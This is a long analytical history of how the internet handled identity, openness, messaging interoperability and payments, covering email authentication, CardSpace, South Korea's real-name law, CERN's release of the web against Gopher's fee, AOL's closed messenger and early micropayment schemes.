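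Some engineers still defended the design long after spam had become a serious problem. In *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, a revision of Postel's standard, Klensin (2008) admitted that mail was "inherently insecure" but called attempts to stop people giving a sender address other than their own "largely misguided". An assistant may send mail for a manager, or a company may want replies to go to a different department. Klensin thought real security required the author to digitally sign the message. Few people outside large organisations do this. *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security* (Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen, 2025) still listed unsolved problems with making it usable.

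### The partial repair

Mail companies instead settled for checking the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. They did so with three additions to the old protocol:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list and compares it with the machine that has connected.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server signs the message. The receiving server fetches the domain's public key and checks that nobody has altered the signed parts.
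- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the domain that passes one of these checks must match the one in the visible "From" line. The owner also publishes an instruction for handling mail that fails.

Without DMARC, a spammer could pass the first two checks using a domain of his own and still show the reader a bank's address.

Legitimate mail can fail these checks. A server that forwards mail is not on the original sender's SPF list, so forwarded messages can fail, and a mailing list that adds a footer can invalidate a DKIM signature. This made companies reluctant to reject mail that failed. *Securing Email* (Jeremy Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) reviewed several measurement studies and found that the largest providers used SPF and DKIM, but many smaller organisations lagged behind and few servers rejected messages with invalid signatures.

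Enforcement improved when Google and Yahoo began requiring all three measures from bulk senders in February 2024. Google reported that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a drop of 265 billion. The improvement depended on two companies with enough of the world's mailboxes to impose terms on everyone else. The underlying protocol has not changed, and Privacy Guides' *Email Security* (2025) still describes it as having essentially no authentication by default. Even when a message passes the checks, they show only that a message from a Gmail address was handled by Gmail, not who opened the account. A fraudster who registers a domain resembling a bank's can also pass every check.

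### X.509 and Privacy Enhanced Mail

The idea of certifying people is older than the mail protocol. Loren Kohnfelder, an MIT undergraduate, invented the certificate in his 1978 bachelor's thesis so that two strangers would not have to look up each other's keys in a central directory every time they communicated.

Ten years later, international standards bodies published a certificate format called X.509. It was part of X.500, a plan for a worldwide online directory that would give every person, computer and printer a globally unique name. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) argues that the directory would probably never exist, because organisations regard their lists of staff and customers as valuable or secret and would not publish them. Its extreme example is the CIA adding its agents. The paper also argues that too many bodies were already assigning names under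 their own rules.

The internet's engineers borrowed the X.509 format for Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM), a system for signing and encrypting email between named people. *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Kent, 1993) set its certificate rules. PEM handled several difficult problems well, including cancelling stolen keys and certifying people who used pseudonyms. But every certificate had to trace back to a single root authority, and Ellison and colleagues think PEM missed its chance to succeed because it waited for this root. Clark and colleagues note that PEM was also slow to support attachments.

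Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991. It had no root authority because users vouched for one another's keys. It spread among enthusiasts, but in a 1999 test with ordinary users, most could not work out how to send an encrypted email.

### Microsoft Passport

Microsoft launched Passport in 1999. It let users sign in to any participating website with one name and password, and an optional "wallet" stored their credit card numbers and addresses. By 2005 Passport was handling more than a billion interactions a day, almost entirely for Microsoft's own sites. Microsoft acknowledges in *About Information Cards and Digital Identity* that few other sites adopted Passport, and that few people used it on the sites that did, because Microsoft's presence seemed out of place.

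After privacy groups complained about Passport in July 2001, the Federal Trade Commission investigated and accused Microsoft of misrepresenting the service's privacy and security. Microsoft had also collected more information than it had told users, according to eWeek's *Feds Chide Microsoft's Passport*. The settlement, announced in August 2002 (FTC 2002), required an independent professional to certify Microsoft's security programme every two years. The commission's chairman said it had acted "even absent known security breaches". Microsoft did not admit breaking the law.

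### The Laws of Identity and CardSpace

Cameron tried to learn from Passport. He called his seven principles "laws" in the scientific sense, meaning testable claims about which identity systems people would accept. They also work as a list of requirements.

| Law | What the designer must do |
|---|---|
| 1. User control and consent | Release identifying information only when the person agrees, and verify who is asking for it |
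| 2. Minimal disclosure | Reveal as little as the purpose allows, such as an age band in place of a date of birth |
| 3. Justifiable parties | Keep out any company or government that has no necessary place in the transaction |
| 4. Directed identity | Give public bodies one well-known identifier, but give a private person a different one at each site |
| 5. Pluralism | Let banks, employers, governments and individuals all issue identities, using different technologies |
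| 6. Human integration | Make requests so predictable that people can recognise a fake |
| 7. Consistent experience | Present every identity in the same way, so that people can compare them and choose |

The fourth law explains why certificates worked for websites and not for people. A certificate shows the same name and key to everyone. This suits a shop, which wants everybody to find it, but a customer's certificate would let all the shops that customer visits combine their records.

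Microsoft built these ideas into CardSpace, software for Windows that displayed a person's identities as cards. A site listed the facts it needed, and CardSpace showed the cards that could supply them. Once the user picked a card, CardSpace asked its issuer, such as a bank, for a signed statement containing only those facts and passed the statement to the site. The user typed no password, so a fake site could not steal one. Each card normally had its own key for each site, and that key was useless anywhere else.

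Hardly any sites adopted CardSpace. By May 2010, participants at a specialist workshop on internet identity had practically stopped talking about information cards, according to *IIW Wrap-Up* (Windley, 2010). In February 2011 Microsoft announced that it would not release the second version of CardSpace. Microsoft's *Beyond Windows CardSpace* attributes the failure to the company giving users their half of the system before website developers had good tools for the other half. Mike Jones, who had worked on CardSpace, wrote on his blog, self-issued, that it had offered no immediate, compelling benefit and had not been easy to use.

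Both explanations fit Arthur's model of adoption. A card was worth little to its owner until sites accepted it, and a site gained little by accepting cards that nobody used. Including CardSpace with Windows put it on a huge number of computers but did nothing to persuade the sites. Microsoft pointed to an industry project with an impressive list of participating companies, but in Upon 2020's *On the Demise of CardSpace*, the project's founder doubted that they had ever planned anything serious.

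The Obama administration tried next. In April 2011 it published the National Strategy for Trusted Identities in Cyberspace, which proposed that private companies issue credentials people could choose to use at many sites, and which allowed pseudonyms. CardSpace's privacy technology had reportedly inspired the plan, according to Pomcor's *After CardSpace, Microsoft Calls for Research on Passwords*. The government paid for pilot projects but did not require any site to accept the credentials. Sites had little reason to accept them voluntarily, because they would have had to rely on another company's checks and settle who would pay if those checks were wrong. The strategy never produced a credential that most Americans could use at most sites.

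### Signing in with Facebook or Google

By then many sites had found an easier solution. Facebook introduced a login service for other companies' sites in 2008, and Google offered a similar one. When a visitor clicks the login button, the site sends the browser to Facebook, where the visitor is probably already logged in. Once the visitor approves the request, Facebook sends the browser back with a temporary code. The site's server then sends the code directly to Facebook and receives the visitor's details.

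Signing in through Facebook or Google avoided CardSpace's difficulty because hundreds of millions of people already had accounts. Sites didn't have to store passwords, and they often received a person's name, photograph and email address. In return, Facebook and Google learned which services each person signed in to, and when. Anyone Facebook suspended could also lose access to accounts elsewhere. Forrester's *CardSpace Is Dead. Long Live Back-Channel Access* (2011) highlighted the direct link between servers, which let a site keep collecting a person's data after they had disconnected.

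Concentration also created a security risk. In September 2018 Facebook disclosed that attackers had stolen the tokens that keep people logged in. The theft turned out to affect about 30 million accounts. The attackers could in principle have used the tokens to get into accounts at other sites, although Facebook said it had found no sign of this.

Facebook's success counts against Cameron's third law. The company had no necessary place in millions of the transactions it joined, and users accepted it because it saved them time. Cameron was right, however, that no single provider would serve every purpose, since banks and tax offices do not accept a Facebook login.

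### The case for staying anonymous

The usual argument for an identity layer is accountability. When anyone can open a new account for free, someone banned from a site can return within minutes, and sites have to treat honest newcomers with suspicion. Fraudsters and people who send threats are also harder to find. As a result, individuals lose savings and suffer harassment, and companies have to pay staff to check accounts.

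Opponents reply that a system that can identify every wrongdoer can also identify everyone else. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the government's instructions to the press on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the authorities information that helped link the account to him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In November 2010 Facebook took down the page "We Are All Khaled Said", which later helped start the Egyptian uprising, because its organiser, Wael Ghonim, was running it under a false name. Facebook restored the page only after a woman outside Egypt lent it her real name.

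People escaping a violent partner need to get advice and keep in touch with friends without being found. They may also be targets of anonymous abuse, but a rule that helps identify the abuser can expose them too. Using the same identifier everywhere increases the danger, because one leak can link a person's account on a medical forum to their entry in an employer's directory. If the leak includes their date of birth, they can't change it as they would a stolen password.

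A separate objection is that sites requiring official proof of identity would shut out people who have none. About 850 million people had no such proof, according to a World Bank estimate published in 2022. These sites would also shut out many migrants whose papers a foreign system does not recognise.

Pseudonyms offer a compromise in which an issuer knows the user's real name, the site does not, and a court can order the issuer to disclose it. PEM and CardSpace both allowed for something similar. This arrangement would protect most people from other users and from the sites themselves, but it would not have protected Shi Tao, because the company that could identify him answered the police's request for information.

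### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tested the argument for accountability nationally. From July 2007, after several notorious cases of online abuse, the law required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. At first it applied to portals with more than 300,000 visitors a day and to slightly smaller news sites. In 2009 it was extended to most sites with more than 100,000 daily visitors. People could still post under nicknames, but the site had to know who they were. Sites usually checked a name against the 13-digit registration number the state gives every citizen.

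The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that abusive comments fell from 13.9 per cent of the total in 2007 to 13 per cent in 2008. Daegon Cho and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a clearer drop in swearing in political comments. It came mainly from people who commented once or twice, while the most active commenters hardly changed. Neither comparison can rule out other causes, but if traceability had strongly deterred abuse, the regulator's figure should have fallen further. Some people moved to foreign sites. Google switched off comments and uploads on the Korean version of YouTube in April 2009 rather than comply, but users could get round this by choosing another country in their settings.

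In July 2011 attackers stole the names, registration numbers and other details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of roughly 50 million people. The rule contributed by giving Korean sites a legal reason to keep collecting registration numbers, though they had already been doing so for years before 2007.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage. The rule discouraged lawful speech, shut out foreigners without a registration number and increased the risk of leaks. The judges also thought the state had gentler methods, such as tracing an offender afterward and awarding damages to the victim. The court struck down a separate real-name rule for election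 periods in 2021.

### Two alternatives, judged separately

Critics who say the internet should have had an identity layer may mean either an optional standard or compulsory real names, and the four tests give different results for each.

An optional standard for proving identity was available as an idea from 1978 and as a detailed specification from 1993. The harm was foreseeable. The standard was impractical in 1982, for the same reasons as built-in encryption, but much less so by the mid-1990s. The difficulty is with the fourth test, because this alternative got a fair trial. From 1996, the web's encryption protocol let a site request a certificate from the visitor as well as presenting its own. Browsers supported the feature, but almost nobody used it outside companies and government offices.

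Some countries have done better. Swedish banks launched a shared identity system, BankID, in 2003, and most Swedish adults now use it. The banks had already checked their customers' identities, and people could immediately use the system for their own bank accounts. That suggests a voluntary identity system can succeed, at least within one country, if its issuers are also its first important users. Cameron put the chance of extending such an agreement worldwide at zero.

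SPF would have been a more modest change to email and easier to defend. It needs no encryption, only a published list of the servers allowed to send a domain's mail, stored in the domain name system, which dates from 1983. Engineers could have built it when spam took off in the mid-1990s, but they published the first proposals only around 2000 and a specification in 2006. It would have broken some forwarding and would not have stopped spam from honestly labelled domains, but an earlier start would probably have spared people much forged mail. The delay before 2000 is regrettable but easier to excuse than the slow enforcement afterwards, because nobody seems to have put forward a specific proposal before then.

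Compulsory real names fare much worse. In 1996 the state of Georgia made it a crime to identify oneself falsely online, and a federal judge blocked the law the next year on free-speech grounds. American legislators therefore probably lacked the authority to require real names. South Korea had the authority, but its rule brought only a small improvement and had serious drawbacks. Real-name registration has lasted in China, where the government can also block foreign sites that people might otherwise move to.

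## The web given away free, while rivals charged or stayed closed

Most identity systems failed because too few people and sites adopted them, but the web grew from about 70 servers in May 1993 to more than 23,000 in early 1995. Many histories credit CERN's decision to give the web's software away. CERN did so in the same spring that the University of Minnesota began charging some users of Gopher, the web's main rival.

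A Gopher user chose from a numbered menu of documents, search tools and other menus, some of them on computers in other countries. The web put its links inside the documents. Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* points out that both were forms of hypertext. Gopher relied on the people who ran servers to organize the menus, while the web let authors make the links. Early web browsers displayed only text on most machines, and few people who compared the two systems in 1992 thought the web was clearly better.

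### Minnesota's fee

The University of Minnesota's copyright notice let anyone use, change and pass on the Gopher software for non-commercial purposes, but commercial use required the university's permission. By 11 March 1993 users were arguing about what that permission would cost. *FYI* (Franks, 1993), a message by a Northwestern University mathematician, mentioned 7.5 per cent of gross receipts and $5,000 a year. Franks had hoped that scholarly journals would publish through Gopher and thought they could not pay this. He expected people to write free servers that would not work with the university's newest version, and he told fellow Gopher users that this was a golden opportunity for the web's developers.

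The fee came from Shih Pau Yen, director of the university's computer centre, who had earlier protected the project from a campus committee that wanted a mainframe system. MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) reports that Yen announced it at the 1993 Gopher conference, but the conference was on 13 April, a month after Franks wrote. The core team never had more than six members, and they also had to answer the university's computer help line. In a letter to users that March, the team explained that budgets were being "slashed" and that the university could not justify spending more on Gopher unless it got something in return.

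The fee applied more narrowly than many users believed. Six months later, Mark McCahill, who led the team, had to correct a trade magazine. Only commercial sites running the university's own server program needed a licence, he explained in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD* (McCahill, 1993). Other programmers had written Gopher servers, and each could set his own terms. The internet's standards engineers had held a session on Gopher in March, but they left licensing out as beyond its scope, according to *Minutes of the Gopher BOF (GOPHER)* (Reynolds, 1993).

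### CERN's release

Tim Berners-Lee and his CERN colleague Robert Cailliau pressed the laboratory to release the web. Berners-Lee later recalled that he had first wanted to use the GNU General Public License, under which anyone who distributes a modified program must share its source code on the same terms. But some large companies distrusted even those conditions, and after the Gopher dispute people were asking him whether CERN would charge too. He decided to ask for a release with no conditions.

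Two CERN directors, Helmut Weber and Walter Hoogland, signed the release of the web software into the public domain on 30 April 1993. They declared that "CERN relinquishes all intellectual property rights to this code" (Smith and Flückiger, *Licensing the Web*). The release covered a basic browser, a basic server and a library of shared code. A week later, Berners-Lee stressed the library in his announcement, *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain* (1993). Programmers had already written more than 14 browsers and similar programs, which would work together if they all used the same code to handle the protocols.

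CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to CERN's 1953 founding treaty, which required the laboratory to publish its results. This may be part of why the directors were willing, but it cannot be the whole reason, because they also declared that the release set no precedent for other CERN software.

CERN had second thoughts about putting the web's software in the public domain, because a company could take software with no owner, change it and sell the result as its own closed product. In November 1994 François Flückiger, who had taken over the web team, kept the copyright on the next version of the server while still letting everyone use and change it for free. CERN soon had a large particle accelerator to build and left the web's development to a consortium at MIT, run by Berners-Lee and funded by member organisations. Minnesota had also needed a way to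 pay for the upkeep of free software, but had found no such consortium.

### Did the fee kill Gopher?

The best traffic counts come from NSFNET, the US research backbone. Wiggins (1993), in *PS chart*, compiled the figures for June 1993, and Lee gathered most of the others.

| Date | Gopher | Web |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | | 0.002% of packets, 127th-largest source |
| June 1993 | About 1.2% of packets, 11th | 0.28%, 21st |
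| September 1993 | 10th | 16th |
| Late 1993 | | About 1% of internet traffic, over 500 servers |
| April 1994 | 6,958 known servers | |
| Spring to mid-1994 | Still growing, then starts to shrink within months | Overtakes Gopher |
| Early 1995 | | 3.6 million pages indexed on 23,550 servers |

In the last months of the backbone's traffic reports, the web passed file transfer to become the backbone's largest source of traffic. Traffic data is sparser after that. Horvath (1995), writing for the backbone's operator, warned that the reports would end that spring because private networks were taking over.

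These counts somewhat overstate use of the web, because a web page with five pictures required six separate transfers, while a Gopher document usually needed one. Wiggins also cautioned that the figures came from samples of traffic on only one American network. But errors of this size cannot explain the web's rise from 0.002 per cent to first place.

The timing weakens the case that the fee caused Gopher's decline. Gopher traffic grew elevenfold in 1993, and Gopher was still gaining servers a year after the dispute. Most Gopher sites belonged to institutions such as universities and libraries, which paid nothing.

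Gopher lost readers more because of Mosaic than because of licensing. Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina released the browser at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois in January 1993, before either licensing decision. It showed pictures inside the text and ran on ordinary personal computers by the end of the year. It could also open Gopher menus, so people who switched kept everything Gopher offered and gained the web. In 1994, faster modems made the wait for pictures tolerable. Paul Lindner, one of Gopher's programmers, told MinnPost that he knew he was on the wrong track in September 1993, when he arrived at Princeton with black-and-white slides and had to follow a colour presentation about the web.

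Mosaic's licence is further evidence against the simple story. NCSA let individuals and universities use Mosaic for free but charged companies that wanted to build it into products, much as Minnesota did with its Gopher server. Few people abandoned the web over this, because nobody needed NCSA's permission to write a competing browser, and CERN's free library gave them a start. Andreessen left to co-found Netscape, which wrote a new browser and outsold the companies that had licensed Mosaic. Gopher's protocol was also public, so people were formally just as free to write their own Gopher software, but McCahill's letter shows how poorly they understood that.

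The fee probably hurt Gopher by discouraging programmers and companies from working on it. According to VDict (2001), Berners-Lee blamed the university's licensing more than the limits of Gopher's protocol. He had a stake in the web's success, but Franks had predicted the same effect at the time. Lee argues that Gopher could have acquired most of the web's features if enough people had worked on it, and that the fee drove them away. He also cites other causes, including NCSA's prestige and even the name "World Wide Web", and doubts that there was a single cause.

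A free Gopher would probably still have lost to Mosaic, only more slowly. The Gopher episode is better evidence that CERN's choice to give the web away mattered. Developers turned against Gopher over a modest fee that most of them would never have paid, and in April 1993 the web was much smaller than Gopher and could not have done without developers' support.

### TCP/IP against the official standards

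The web ran on TCP/IP, which had just won out over a rival set of network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The International Organization for Standardization began work on OSI in 1977 as a complete family of protocols that any manufacturer could use. European governments, most large computer companies and the US government backed it, and from August 1990 US federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. Even the Defense Department, which had funded the development of TCP/IP, planned to switch.

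The internet protocols and OSI were both published standards, so this was not a contest between open and closed. OSI was in some ways more ambitious, since its designers planned for signed email and a worldwide directory, neither of which the internet had. X.509 certificates were invented for that directory.

But TCP/IP already worked. From 1983 it came with the version of the Unix operating system that Berkeley distributed to universities at little cost. Anyone could read the TCP/IP specifications for free, while the OSI documents cost money. National delegations and rival manufacturers negotiated the OSI standards and often settled disagreements by allowing several options, so two products could both comply and still fail to communicate. By the time usable OSI products appeared, a buyer who wanted to reach other networks needed TCP/IP. Many agencies satisfied the federal rule by buying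 OSI software and leaving it unused, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

The victory had a drawback. In 1992 the board that oversaw the internet's architecture proposed solving the coming shortage of addresses by adopting OSI's packet format, which allowed much longer addresses. Engineers revolted, partly because they did not want the official standards bodies in charge, and the board backed down. The engineers designed IPv6 instead, and much of the world still hasn't moved to it.

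### AOL, CompuServe and Prodigy

Most Americans who went online in the early 1990s did so through a closed service. The provider ran the computers, supplied the software, chose the content and charged by the month or the hour. France had a national equivalent in Minitel. Roger Cochetti directed internet policy at IBM, which part-owned Prodigy, one of the American services. In The Hill's *I helped write the rules for the internet in the 1990s*, he recalls that most experts expected closed services to keep growing alongside the internet. He thinks they had an advantage, because an operator that controlled everything could provide security and restrict content in ways that were difficult or impossible on the open network.

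Some customers disliked that control. In 1990, Prodigy decided to charge 25 cents for each message beyond 30 a month. Some members organised a protest, and the company closed their accounts.

The closed services lost mainly on content. A publisher needed a contract to appear on AOL and then reached only AOL's customers, whereas a publisher with a web server could reach anyone with a browser. Microsoft launched its own closed service in August 1995 and began rebuilding it around the web within months. AOL bought CompuServe's consumer business in 1998. AOL did very well for several years by selling access to the web, and passed 25 million subscribers in the early 2000s. It stopped keeping content closed, but still kept its members' conversations closed to other services.

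### Messaging, contact lists and profiles

Any mail server can use the domain name in an email address to find where to deliver the message, so one provider can send mail to another without asking permission. AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), which AOL opened to non-subscribers in 1997, instead used screen names that worked only on AOL's servers. Those servers also stored each person's list of friends and showed which of them were online.

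In July 1999 Microsoft released a messenger that could log in to AIM. AOL blocked it, Microsoft found a way round the block, and the two companies repeated this for months until Microsoft gave up. AOL objected, fairly, that Microsoft was asking people for their AOL passwords, but AOL was also protecting the largest messaging network.

Jeremie Miller, a programmer in Iowa, was already building a shared protocol called Jabber, which he announced in January 1999. It used email-style addresses and let anyone run a server that exchanged messages with the others, an arrangement called federation. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a standard in 2004 under the name XMPP. The task force had also been developing a competing messaging standard, which Microsoft and IBM preferred, so companies that wanted to cooperate had no single protocol to adopt.

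The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had its best chance to intervene in January 2001, when AOL needed approval to merge with Time Warner, the media and cable company. The commission feared that AOL's lead in messaging would reinforce itself, so it barred AOL from offering advanced messaging services, such as video chat, over Time Warner's cable lines until AOL either adopted a public standard for connecting with rivals, signed contracts to connect with several of them, or proved that the restriction no longer served the public.

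The condition did not cover the text messages that people were sending. AOL could comply by not offering video over cable, and AIM stayed closed. In August 2003 the FCC lifted the condition because Microsoft and Yahoo had gained ground. The FCC was right that AOL would not dominate messaging, and AIM shut down in 2017. But AOL's rivals ran closed networks too, so the competition that satisfied the FCC did not let people message across networks. An exception came in 2006, when Microsoft and Yahoo linked their messengers for six years.

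Google made the most serious voluntary attempt to open a big messaging network. It launched Google Talk on XMPP, an open messaging standard, in 2005 and let it connect to other servers in early 2006. None of the other big messaging networks opened up in return. Spammers used outside servers to send Google's users unwanted contact requests, and in early 2013 Google restricted such requests. That May, Microsoft connected its mail service to Google's chat without letting Google's users reach Microsoft's in the same way, and Google's chief executive, Larry Page, complained publicly. The same week, Google introduced Hangouts, which did not connect to outside servers, so people who moved to it could no longer message their contacts there.

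Open formats for contact lists and profiles had even less chance of succeeding. From 2000 a small group of web developers promoted FOAF ("friend of a friend"), a format for listing your profile and acquaintances on your own site, but ordinary people could do little with this information once they had published it. Facebook let new members import their contacts from Gmail but would not export its members' lists to Google, and in November 2010 Google cut off the imports in protest. The web consortium did not publish a full standard for federated social networks, ActivityPub, until 2018. Mastodon uses it and Meta's Threads uses it in part, but most people's profiles remain on services that do not.

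### What the European rules have achieved

The European Union's Digital Markets Act tries to open messaging after the fact by requiring the largest services to connect with any competitor that asks, while keeping messages encrypted from end to end. The European Commission applied this duty to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, and Meta had to publish its terms in March 2024. The duty first covered text messages and files between two people, with group chats to follow by September 2025 and calls by September 2027. The Commission did not apply it to Apple's iMessage because it decided that too few businesses depended on the service.

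Meta began connecting WhatsApp to outside services in Europe in November 2025, about twenty months after the duty took effect. The first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, were small and little known. WhatsApp users had to switch the feature on, and it worked only on phones. By the start of 2026, Meta and its partners had shown that separate companies could exchange encrypted messages, which critics had doubted, but very few people had a reason to message across apps.

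The main obstacle was that the law compels only the largest company to connect. Signal and Threema, two competitors known for privacy, declined because they did not want to lower their standards or share user information with Meta. A new service can now let its customers reach anyone on WhatsApp who opts in, and no newcomer had comparable access in 2001. Whether this will matter depends on how many people opt in. They have little reason to while the connected services are so small, which is Arthur's problem again, at a stage when changing course has become hard.

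### The case for closed services

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, made the best argument for closed messaging in 2016. A company that controls both the servers and the apps can change them together, while a federated protocol, which many operators run, changes only as fast as the slowest of them. WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of a billion people that April. Email users had been able to encrypt since 1991, but hardly any did. Competing telephone companies have exchanged text messages for decades, and the basic service still has no encryption.

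Closed services can also fight spam more easily, since they can see how every account behaves and close those that send it. Police, parents and harassed users know which company to complain to. In a federation, the offender's account may be on a server run by someone abroad or by a volunteer with no staff.

These are real advantages, but open protocols are easier to change than Marlinspike suggests, as the spread of HTTPS and authenticated bulk email shows. Both changes needed a few large companies to pressure the others, so openness did not remove concentrated power. It did let dissatisfied users change providers and still reach the same people. To fight spam, email providers refuse messages from badly run servers. The argument about responsibility is strongest for serious abuse, although a single responsible company can ignore complaints, and its users cannot leave without losing their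 contacts.

### The four tests, applied to both decisions

Instead of opening the web, CERN could have kept the rights and charged businesses. Minnesota was trying this, so the option was available, and CERN could probably have afforded the lawyers. But this alternative fails the fourth test, because a charge would have given programmers a reason to abandon a system with about 70 servers, and the closed services show how hard it was to attract publishers who needed permission.

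Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, raises a different objection in a 2022 essay for ProMarket. She argues that early enthusiasm for openness and individual freedom helped to justify new closed platforms, which profited from freely shared content while gathering users' data. Her account of the period's politics is persuasive, but it does not follow that CERN should have attached conditions, and the release looks like the right decision. Even the General Public License that Berners-Lee first wanted applies to people who distribute software, and Google and Facebook mostly run theirs on their own machines, so it would probably have constrained them little.

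Leaving the social layer closed is harder to defend, at least for messaging. Jabber existed by 1999, and the FCC described the danger of a self-reinforcing network in 2001. AOL had good commercial reasons to refuse to connect with rivals, because connecting would have given up its main advantage. But the FCC could easily have required it to connect, because AOL wanted the merger and the market was still small. The FCC could have applied its condition to text messages and extended the same duty to any rival that connected.

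It is uncertain whether such a network would have lasted. Google's experience suggests that spam would have grown, and early XMPP worked badly on phones, where most messaging moved after 2009. But Google was one company federating with a few small servers, while a link between AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo would have covered most users from the first day. Microsoft and Yahoo connected their services for six years, which suggests that such a link was workable. The FCC's narrow condition therefore looks like a missed opportunity, though perhaps not a large one if people would later have left for closed phone apps anyway.

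The same criticism does not apply to profiles and contact lists, because nobody in 2001 had a working design for sharing them across companies, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. A shared format would also have made it easier for strangers to collect people's personal details and lists of friends. In 2018 the public learned that an app had harvested data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through their friends, for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The app used a connection that Facebook had opened to outside developers.

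## How advertising came to pay for the web

CERN's release made the web's software free, but the people who reported news, built search engines and ran servers still had to be paid. AOL and Prodigy billed their customers every month. Websites had no such income, and most of the big ones that did not sell goods came to depend on advertising.

Three separate decisions led to a web funded by advertising that tracks people. Engineers left payment out of the web's protocols, browser makers let advertising companies track people from site to site, and the US government let the companies collecting the data set their own privacy rules. A person can regret the tracking without regretting the advertising, since newspapers sold advertisements for centuries without knowing which articles each subscriber read.

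### Status code 402

In 1995 an economist told David Clark that the internet was really about routing money, and that he had "screwed up the money routing protocols". When Clark said he had not designed any, the economist replied, "That's what I said." Clark, who tells the story in Woods's *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (2026), now thinks companies such as Facebook solved the problem instead and built huge businesses on the profits.

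The omission made sense in the 1970s, when the government paid for the network and keeping records for billing came last among the designers' seven goals. The web's designers had more reason to think about payment, and they began designing a way to handle it. A web server answers each request with a numbered code, such as 404 when it cannot find a page. Code 402 means "Payment Required". A server would send it with a list of the charging systems it accepted, and the browser would repeat the request with an extra line, "ChargeTo", naming an account. W3C's *HTTP Request fields* (1992) recommended that this line also give the most the user was willing to pay.

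But the specification defined no accounts to charge. In November 1995 Fielding (1995), an editor of the HTTP standard, told a programmer who asked about the payment line that it had "no known implementation". Twenty years later, Carvalho (2015) asked Berners-Lee about code 402 and reported his answer to a mailing list. Berners-Lee said he had "scribbled down" the code because he wanted the web to carry both paid and unpaid material, and he had thought it important enough to number it ahead of 403, the code for a refusal. According to MDN's *402 Payment Required*, the code still has no agreed meaning and no browser supports it. A draft standard, the IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), would define a meaning that might suit AI agents that buy things.

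Reserving a number was easier than running a payment system, which required somebody to hold the accounts, move the money and deal with fraud. Marc Andreessen has said that Netscape approached banks and card companies about building payments into its browser, without success.

### DigiCash, First Virtual and Millicent

Start-ups tried to supply the payment system that the web's protocols lacked. First Virtual, which opened in October 1994, avoided encryption. A customer gave a card number by telephone and received a code to use on websites, and First Virtual emailed the customer to confirm each purchase. It charged the seller 29 cents plus 2 per cent of the price, so a seller would have lost about 19 cents on each 10-cent article.

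DigiCash, founded by the cryptographer David Chaum, offered something closer to banknotes. The customer's computer picked a long random number, *m*, to serve as a coin. It disguised the coin by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *r* was another random number and *e* was part of the bank's public key. The bank signed the result and deducted the coin's value from the customer's account. Signing turned *m* × *r*ᵉ into *m*ᵈ × *r*, where *d* was the bank's private key. The customer's computer divided by *r*, leaving *m*ᵈ, a signed coin that the bank had never seen. When a shop later presented the coin, the bank could check the signature and its list of spent coins, but it could not tell who had withdrawn the coin.

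Mark Twain Bank of St Louis began issuing these coins in 1995. About three years later, roughly 5,000 customers and 300 merchants were using them. DigiCash went bankrupt in November 1998. Chaum said he could not get enough merchants to attract customers, or enough customers to attract merchants. CardSpace later failed for the same reason.

In 1995, researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation described Millicent, a system designed for payments as small as a tenth of a cent. A customer made one card payment of a few dollars to a broker and received "scrip", a voucher valid at only one publisher. The publisher's server could check the scrip with a quick calculation, without contacting a bank. Digital ran trials but never built a large market. Because Millicent made each sale very cheap to process, its failure suggests that transaction fees were not the only obstacle.

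### Minitel's telephone bill

France had a working payment system for online services before the web existed. From 1984, a Minitel user could dial a number, type the name of a service and pay by the minute, often about one franc. The charge appeared on the household's telephone bill, so users didn't need a card or an account with any service. Minitel had about 25,000 services at its peak. In 1998 it still took in about €830 million, of which the telephone company passed some €520 million to the service providers.

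This worked because one company already billed almost every household. The state telephone monopoly gave away terminals, carried the calls and set the rates. At first, the government let only press publishers use the billing system. Charging by the minute rewarded slow services, and erotic chat lines were among the most profitable. In the United States, where several companies shared the telephone business, callers could pay for recorded information and chat through "900 numbers". So many people complained about deceptive charges that Congress regulated these services in 1992.

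In Japan, telephone billing worked for a service much closer to the web. NTT DoCoMo, the country's largest mobile operator, launched i-mode in 1999. Approved sites could charge up to 300 yen a month through the customer's phone bill, and DoCoMo kept 9 per cent.

### Why small payments put people off

A micropayment is an online payment of a few cents or less, small enough to charge for a single page. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had done work for DigiCash, argued in 1999 that better technology would not make micropayments popular. Before buying a page, a reader has to guess whether it is worth the price, which is hard without reading it, and later has to check the bill. For someone whose time is worth $18 an hour, four seconds of thought are worth two cents, twice the price of a one-cent page. Software could pay automatically, but only if the user first told it what each kind of page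 was worth.

The writer Clay Shirky made a similar case in 2000. In 2003 he added that publishing online had become so cheap that many people did it for pleasure or reputation, so a writer who charged even a cent would lose readers to others who charged nothing.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the history of communications pricing, argued in 2003 that customers prefer flat rates even when paying by use would cost them less. Sellers often earn more with flat rates. Suppose one reader values a sports article at 8 cents and a political one at 2, and another reader values them the other way round. Selling each article separately for 8 cents brings in 16 cents, because each reader buys only one. If the publisher sells the pair for 10 cents, both readers buy it, so each gets both articles and the publisher earns 20 cents.

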